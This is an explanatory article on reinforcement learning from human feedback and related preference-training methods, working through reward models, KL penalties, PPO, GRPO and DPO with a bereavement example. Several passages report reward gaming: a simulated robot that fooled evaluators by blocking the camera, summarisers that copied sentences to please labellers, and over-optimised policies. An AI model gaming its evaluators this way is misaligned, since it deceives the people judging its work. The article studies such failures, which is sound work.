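# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its variants in chat model training

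## How a chat model is trained on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use many such judgements to build a second model that scores outputs, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. The method began with simulated robots and video games, and became famous when OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT and said it was trained with RLHF. People often use the name for a whole family of methods, more exactly called preference training. This family also includes methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), in which developers train the chat model directly on the judgements, without a separate scoring model.

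### From predicting text to imitating answers

A chat model starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions with it. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

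A base model can handle a request worse than a half-finished sentence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments. This is a good prediction, because such a request would normally appear on a web page in a list of writing exercises.

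The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts (the text a user types), have people write good answers to them, and continue the same next-token training on these examples alone. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. After SFT, the model answers when someone asks it something.

A model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't necessarily answer well. SFT raises the probability of one particular answer, token by token, though most prompts have many acceptable answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that this objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate weak examples along with strong ones. OpenAI mentioned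 a subtler problem in the ChatGPT announcement. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the example reflects what its human writer knew. If the writer includes a date the model never learned, the example trains the model to state dates confidently even when it doesn't know them.

Judging something is often easier than doing it. Most people could say which of two letters of condolence they would rather receive, for example, but few could write a good one on demand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that where checking an answer is simpler than generating one, a model can learn to check answers more easily than it can learn to generate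 them from the same data. The paper found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the other explanations it examined for the success of reinforcement learning in this setting.

The gap does not appear on every task. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) studied a narrow task, diagnosing failures in the training of AI models, where a program can grade each answer. In their pilot, SFT on 1,200 example answers raised the score on the hard questions from 0.31 to 0.785. When they added reinforcement learning after SFT, they detected no further gain on familiar questions and a gain of about a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones. However, the examples in that setting contained right answers for the model to imitate, and most messages to a chat model have no such answer.

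### One prompt through the four steps

If a user wrote "I'm struggling with a loss", a base model might well continue with "of appetite since I changed medication". A chat model should reply to the user, and it could do so in at least three ways without making a factual error. A religious reply could be "I'm so sorry. God is close to the broken-hearted, and prayer may help you feel it." A secular reply could be "I'm so sorry. Grief has no set timetable, and it can help to talk to a friend or a counsellor." A mixed reply could be "I'm so sorry. Some people lean on faith at a time like this, others on friends or a counsellor. Which feels closer to you?"

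**Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer trains the base model on example answers, as above. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the resulting model can give only these three answers, and gives the secular one 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. Researchers call these probabilities the policy, which for any prompt is a distribution over possible answers. The rest of training changes the policy, so the developer keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has moved.

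**Collecting comparisons.** The model generates several answers to the prompt, and a paid labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which contain the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A labeller who ranks the mixed answer first, the secular second and the religious third has produced three pairs. Labellers could instead score each answer out of ten, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores and that comparisons were almost as useful.

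Another labeller might well have reversed that ranking. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to only one labeller to save money. The data therefore usually contain one judgement per pair, with no indication of whether another labeller would have agreed.

**Training a reward model.** The developer takes a copy of the SFT model and replaces the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The developer then trains this reward model on the pairs until chosen answers tend to get higher rewards than rejected ones. Only the differences between rewards matter. Say the mixed answer gets 2, the secular 1 and the religious 0. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about how scores relate to choices, predicts that 73% of judgements will favour an answer with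 a one-point lead and 88% an answer with a two-point lead. The reward model is useful because it can score answers no person has seen. Ouyang and colleagues ran their last stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, it scores some strange texts too highly, and the policy tends to learn to produce them. To limit this, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts away from the reference model.

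The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is calculated by sampling answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely give. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

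In the example, changing β greatly changes how often the policy gives each answer. With β at 1, the policy that best balances reward against penalty gives the mixed answer about 62% of the time, the secular answer 30% and the religious answer 8%. With β at 0.25, it gives the mixed answer 98% of the time and the religious answer about once in 3,000 replies. The same reward scores imply that labellers would prefer the religious answer to the mixed one in about one comparison in eight. A preference that is less common among labellers can therefore nearly disappear from the policy's replies, even if nobody decided that it should. Real training only approximates this optimum, and a real model has far more than three possible replies.

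Researchers distinguish online training, which uses answers the current policy has just produced, from offline training, which uses a fixed set collected beforehand. The reinforcement learning step is online because the policy keeps producing new answers to be scored. The human judgements behind the reward model may still be old, and some authors instead use "online" and "offline" to describe whether those judgements are collected during training or beforehand. Ziegler and colleagues compared both ways of collecting judgements. For summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh judgements 71% of the time. Fresh judgements made no difference for the easier task of continuing a story in a given style.

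### From backflips to ChatGPT

Learning a reward from people predates chat models. Lambert traces the idea to systems in which a person scored a software agent's actions one by one. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the version that led to today's methods. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The agent never received the game's score or any other official reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

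OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but it produced a clumsier one. The post also describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, and evaluators rewarded it because it looked like a grasp.

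Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, and ran into much the same problem. Their summarising models were "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked the results, possibly because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labellers and sending them comparisons in large batches, and produced summaries that labellers preferred to those written by people. Ouyang and colleagues then moved from a single task to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. They produced InstructGPT, whose answers labellers preferred to GPT-3's, and their sequence of training steps became standard. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, trained by the same methods with slight changes in how trainers produced the data.

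RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Lambert describes three kinds of training after the base model: SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which replaces the preference with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. The third has grown fastest, but it can't be used for the grieving user because no automatic check can determine which of the three answers is correct.

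### What the evidence can show

Mathematical proofs about preference training hold only under their assumptions. Swamy and colleagues prove that training through a reward model and training directly on the preference pairs lead to the same final policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of preferences and that the optimisation is perfect. In practice, training with a reward model and fresh answers usually works better. At least one of these assumptions therefore fails in real training, which narrows the search for the cause of the difference.

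To find out which, they ran controlled experiments on one summarisation task, using a family of small open models called Pythia and the same optimiser throughout. Holding these fixed made it possible to attribute a difference in results to a particular cause. But a cause isolated in small models summarising Reddit posts may matter less, or differently, in a much larger model used for conversations about subjects such as bereavement.

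Reports from developers and observations of deployed models concern the systems people actually use, but they seldom establish why something happened. In the ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was often too wordy. It attributed this to trainers who preferred longer answers and to over-optimisation, the point at which pushing the reward-model score higher makes answers worse. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had data that outsiders lacked. But it remains an informed guess, because the announcement describes no training run in which only the trainers changed.

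Surveys measure people's views or a model's answers, but not what caused them. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers shows that they differed, but not what they differed over or how their differences affected the model. Researchers also put questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated poll of values in many countries, to a chat model and compare its answers with those of people in a particular country, but this doesn't explain why the model answers as it does. If a model hardly ever gives the religious answer to the grieving user, the cause could be the text it first learned from, the example answers, the labellers' choices or a small β.

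Trials of remedies come closer to establishing a cause, because the researchers deliberately change something. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a preference dataset called *Community Alignment* because standard data collection fails to teach models certain preferences. Training on such data can show that different comparisons produce different answers, but only the people concerned can report whether they are better off with those answers.

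## The mathematics of reward models and policy gradients

A labeller who compares two replies records only which one is better. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply the policy might write, and labellers have not compared most of those. The Bradley–Terry model converts the comparisons into scores. Given the scores and a KL penalty, a short formula describes the optimal policy, which algorithms such as PPO try to approximate.

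### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a positive strength, $p$, and assumes that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so researchers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and work with the score $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

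$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. For a one-point lead this is 1/(1 + 0.368), which is where the earlier figure of 73% comes from. A three-point lead gives 95%. (The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers is a different quantity. Two labellers who each pick the same favourite 73% of the time will agree with each other in only 61% of cases.)

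Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to the theory of discrete choice, which researchers first used to describe how people tell similar stimuli apart and choose a means of transport. In it, a labeller perceives each answer's score plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the chance of each choice is exactly the logistic function above. An unexpected choice therefore counts as noise around a shared score, even if it came from a labeller with different tastes.

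The assumption also restricts how preferences combine. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A scores two points higher than C and must beat it 88% of the time, whatever the three answers are about. Lambert describes the formula as an approximation that often works well.

To fit the scores, the developer looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is a product of one factor $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ per pair, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

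$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \quad \text{averaged over all pairs.}$$

The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 1.31 if it trails by one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the reward model's update, and its size equals the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected answer being the better one. That probability is 0.73 when the chosen answer trails by one point and 0.12 when it leads by two.

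Suppose 100 labellers judge the same pair of answers and 73 choose the first. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two reward scores is log(73/27), or about 1, so the fitted gap reflects how the labellers split. Usually, though, each pair gets only one judgement. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the gap widens, and the gap is limited only because the same model must also fit other pairs. This is one reason repeated passes over the data risk overfitting. Lambert reports that developers most often make only one pass to avoid it.

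A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but these are far from independent. InstructGPT's developers found that their reward model overfitted when they scattered such pairs through the training data, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and gave each pair less weight. Ziegler and colleagues instead had labellers pick the best of four continuations. Their loss used the chosen continuation's share of the total strength, $e^{r_c}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$, which is the pairwise formula with four continuations in the denominator instead of two.

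### What a score can mean

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A condolence that a reward model scores 4 therefore isn't necessarily better of its kind than a recipe it scores 1. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun advise either fixing the constant by convention or interpreting the scores only by the comparisons and rankings they imply.

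Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's own outputs. The shift is harmless, but after the rescaling a one-point gap no longer corresponds to a 73% preference. The rescaling also changes the meaning of β, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Two projects that both report a β of 0.1 may therefore allow the policy to move very different distances from the original model.

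At each token, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. The reward model's last layer is a set of weights that combine this list into one score. The developer reads the score at the final token, when the model has processed the whole answer. Liu, Shi and Sun give the list's length as 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. If the developer trained only the last layer, the task would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two answers' lists. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the model also learns what to put in the lists.

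The standard loss also ignores whether a labeller found one answer much better or only slightly better. When the preference was strong, Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, so that the model had to score them further apart. According to Lambert, they dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as they scaled up.

### The best policy for a given reward

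Once the reward model is fixed, the developer wants a policy $\pi$ that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average reward of answers drawn from the policy, minus β times the KL divergence. Its maximum has a simple form. Multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

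$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

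The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

If three possible answers have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, their exponential factors with β = 1 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
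|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The weights add up to 2.79, and dividing each by this total gives the fifth column. Halving β squares the exponential factors, which makes the last column much more lopsided. The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35 and then 1.76, while the KL divergence rises from zero to 0.32 and then 0.92.

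The best policy still gives answer A, which has the lowest reward, 18% of the time, because always giving C would incur too large a KL penalty. A policy that always gave C would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61. At β = 1 its objective would be 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 from leaving the model unchanged.

In the ratio of two answers' probabilities, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

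Only the difference in rewards remains, so the arbitrary constant in the scores cancels out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this cancellation. Under the formula, an answer that has zero probability in the reference model stays at zero however high its reward, and an answer that the reference model rarely gives needs a large reward to become common.

Besides guarding against a faulty reward model, the penalty can make closeness to the reference model part of what counts as a good answer. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation, for instance whether it was happy, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

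### Why training has to work from samples

$Z$ is easy to compute by hand for three answers, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments could take about $10^{113}$ forms. Computing the sum would require a reward for each of them.

Estimating the sum from samples works only near the reference model. For one task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, but they couldn't draw enough samples for larger KL divergences. In their sentiment task they allowed a divergence of 10. A typical answer from the policy is then about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times less likely under the reference model than under the policy, so most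 samples from the reference model would be of no use.

The policy gradient avoids $Z$ altogether, because it only asks which small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ would raise the average reward. Write $R(y)$ for the reward of an answer. The average reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) R(y)$, and its gradient is $\sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)$. This is still a sum over all answers, but the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and so

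$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own answers, so it can be estimated by sampling. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, samples some answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make each answer more likely in proportion to its reward. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person or a program. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the update has a term for each token.

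Used as it stands, the estimate is very noisy. Suppose the reward model happens to give every answer a score near 100. Every sampled answer then gets a strong push upwards, good or bad, and the good ones come out ahead only after a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, $b$, that doesn't depend on the answer. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so

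$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. To include the KL penalty, training uses the penalised reward $R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which depends on the parameters and so adds an extra term to the gradient. This term averages to zero by the same identity that makes the baseline term average to zero.

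In the three-answer example, the average reward at the start is 0.7, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. Training makes C more common and A rarer. This increases C's penalty and gives A a bonus for being rarer than it is under the reference model. At the optimum for β = 1, C has a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.97, and A has a reward of 0 plus a bonus of 1.03. Both totals are 1.03, as is B's, so all three advantages are zero and the gradient is zero.

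### Proximal policy optimization

PPO extends this basic scheme with a second network that provides a baseline for each token, and a clipping rule that lets the algorithm take several gradient steps on the same batch of answers.

At the start of each round, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the system records the probability the policy assigned to each token. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 answers for summaries and 1,024 for style tasks, with about two million answers in total.

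The reward model scores the whole answer, and the last token receives this score. Every token also receives a KL penalty, equal to −β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The reward therefore falls by 0.69β when the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, and rises by the same amount when it makes the token half as likely. An answer that hits the length limit is cut off before it ends, and its score would mean little, so developers commonly give it a fixed penalty instead.

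A value network predicts the remaining reward at each point in the answer. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the reward that actually followed. Suppose the policy writes "Sorry for your loss", the reward model scores it 2, and β is 0.1.

| Token | Log of policy/reference ratio | Reward at this token | Reward still to come | Value network's prediction | Advantage |
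|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| for | 0.7 | −0.07 | 1.90 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| your | −0.2 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 1.60 | 0.37 |
| loss | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 0.05 |

The network makes each prediction before the policy picks the token. By the last word it already predicted that the answer would succeed, so that word gets almost no credit, and most of the credit goes to the opening. Real systems usually smooth these numbers with generalized advantage estimation, which starts from the one-step prediction error at each token. This error is the reward received there plus the change in the prediction, which for "for" is −0.07 + 1.60 − 1.30 = 0.23. The method then adds the errors at later tokens, multiplying by another factor of λ for each step ahead. Setting λ = 1 gives the advantage in the table, which depends on how this one answer happened to turn out, while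 λ = 0 keeps only the token's own error and so relies on the value network being accurate.

The last step updates the policy, usually between one and four times per batch. After the first update the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to the probability recorded at sampling. It then limits what the ratio can do:

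$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\right),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2, and clipping replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Say a token had probability 0.10 at sampling. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If a good token has slipped to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and the gradient pulls the probability back up.

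Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping compares the policy with its version at the start of the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the same frozen reference model throughout training. Without the KL penalty (β = 0), the policy could drift far from the reference model through many small clipped steps.

The original evidence for clipping comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version using a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. A chat model starts from a competent reference model and changes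 much less, so it may need less protection. Zeng and colleagues report the argument that gradients in language-model training aren't noisy enough to justify PPO's precautions.

### Baselines from a group of answers

The value network takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. Its task is also hard, since it must predict a score at every token when the reward model gives one only at the end. However, a chat model can answer the same prompt several times, so the expected reward for one answer can be estimated from the rewards of the others instead.

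The leave-one-out method, known as RLOO, uses the average score of the other answers in the group as each answer's baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the whole group's average from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to the grieving user score 3, 1, 0 and 0, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.22.

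| Score | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |

Without the division, the two methods would differ only by a constant factor. Subtracting the group average gives 2, 0, −1 and −1, and multiplying these by 4/3 gives the leave-one-out column. Lambert shows that for any group of $G$ answers, the factor is $G/(G-1)$.

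If the four scores had been 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the leave-one-out advantages would be a tenth as large, but the GRPO advantages would be the same, even though in Bradley–Terry terms a lead of 3 points means that 95% of judgements favour the better answer and a lead of 0.3 means 57%. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores but doesn't divide the KL penalty, which has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the answers' scores differ least, and the formula for the best policy no longer holds with a single β for all prompts.

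A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert points out that this has a disadvantage on hard problems. When only one answer in a large group is correct, the division amplifies the signal from it, and the model may most need to learn from that rare success. The argument is stronger for mathematics, where the success is real, than for condolences, where a small difference in score may be noise.

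Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, so "Sorry" and "loss" would get equal credit. The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Each token in a 400-word answer therefore carries about a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-word answer. Longer bad answers are penalized less per token, which can train the policy to make bad answers longer. Other versions weight all tokens equally.

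The methods differ in where they put the KL penalty as well. Leave-one-out training usually adds up the penalty over the answer and subtracts it from the score before comparing answers. GRPO keeps it out of the advantages and adds it to the loss as a separate term, for which it uses the estimate

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

at each token. The plain log ratio is sometimes negative for a single token, though its average can't be. This estimate has the same average and is never negative. For a token that the policy has made twice as likely as the reference model it gives 0.19, and for one it has made half as likely 0.31, where the log ratio would give 0.69 and −0.69.

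*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question and set β to 0.04. Its 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on a benchmark of competition problems. Training can therefore succeed without a value network, although the gain over the starting model doesn't show that GRPO is better than PPO. *DeepSeekMath* also made only one update per batch, so the ratio $\rho$ was always 1 and the clip had no effect. This made the method close to REINFORCE with a good baseline. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a general chat model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that this brought the model closer to human preferences and improved benchmark results, especially where examples for supervised fine-tuning were scarce.

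### What the optimum leaves open

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the best policy for a given reward, reference model and β, but training may not find it. The derivation lets the probability of every answer vary freely, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so a change that improves one reply alters others. The training samples are also often slightly out of date, because large systems generate answers on some machines while updating the policy on others.

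Ziegler and colleagues could measure the shortfall in one case, where an automatic sentiment score replaced the human labellers, so they knew the true reward. After two million continuations, as many as in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below the estimated optimum for the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. This is encouraging, but the model had only 124 million parameters, the continuations were 24 tokens long, and the check wasn't feasible at the larger divergences where reward was highest.

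They also found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For a fixed reward and β, the optimum is unique, so at least some of those runs had not reached it. They then adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. Lambert reports that most current systems keep β fixed.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the reward is right, and the exponential magnifies errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by δ points, the odds of that answer under the best policy rise by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives some strange reply once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it one point above the ordinary replies when it should score them equally. At β = 1, the best policy gives the strange reply about once in 3,700 times, too rarely for anyone to notice. At β = 0.1, the factor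 is about 22,000, and the best policy gives the strange reply 69% of the time. A more powerful optimiser would only reach that policy sooner, so over-optimisation can arise even when the reward model is accurate on nearly everything it has been tested on.

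## The mathematics of learning directly from comparisons

The formula for the best policy derives that policy from a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts the formula to find the reward that would make any given policy the best one. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, much as they would fit a reward model, without reinforcement learning.

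### Deriving the DPO loss

The proof of the formula for $\pi^*$ already contained the equation they needed:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The first term needs only the two models' probabilities for the answer. The second, which nobody can compute, is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two scores:

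$$r(y_c) - r(y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}.$$

The loss for a reward model was $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$. Putting the right-hand side in place of the reward difference, and the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right).$$

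Training normally starts from the reference model, so each logarithm is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. If $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes for the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r))$.

The quantity $\beta\Delta$ acts as a reward and is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences. Subtracting $\beta \log Z$ from a reward function only shifts the arbitrary constant for each prompt and leaves exactly $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

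At each training step the developer runs both answers of each pair through the policy and the frozen reference model, adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and adjusts the policy. The policy generates no text during training, and the developer doesn't need to keep a reward model or value network in memory. Ideally the answers come from the reference model. If a public dataset contains answers from a model that isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference model, which brings the reference closer to the model that wrote the answers.

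### What an update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_r - \Delta_c)\big)\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\right].$$

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient. The term in brackets pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front sets the size of the push. As with a reward model, it is weighted by the probability that the rejected answer is the better one, here computed from the implicit rewards and multiplied by β. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

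With β = 0.1, one pair might go through these values:

| Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | β × difference | Loss | Weight (before multiplying by β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| −3 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the chosen answer has become 2.7 times as likely and the rejected one about a seventh as likely, as one would hope. In the last row, the chosen answer is only a twentieth as likely as at the start, but the loss is lower because the rejected answer has fallen even further and the loss depends only on the difference between the two.

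### When both answers become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the chosen answers' probability during such training. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers must become more likely. Suppose a labeller compared only the mixed and the religious replies to the grieving user, each of which began at 30%. If their log-probabilities fall by 3 and 8, they end at 1.5% and 0.01%, and the secular reply ends with the remaining 98.5%, although no one has judged it.

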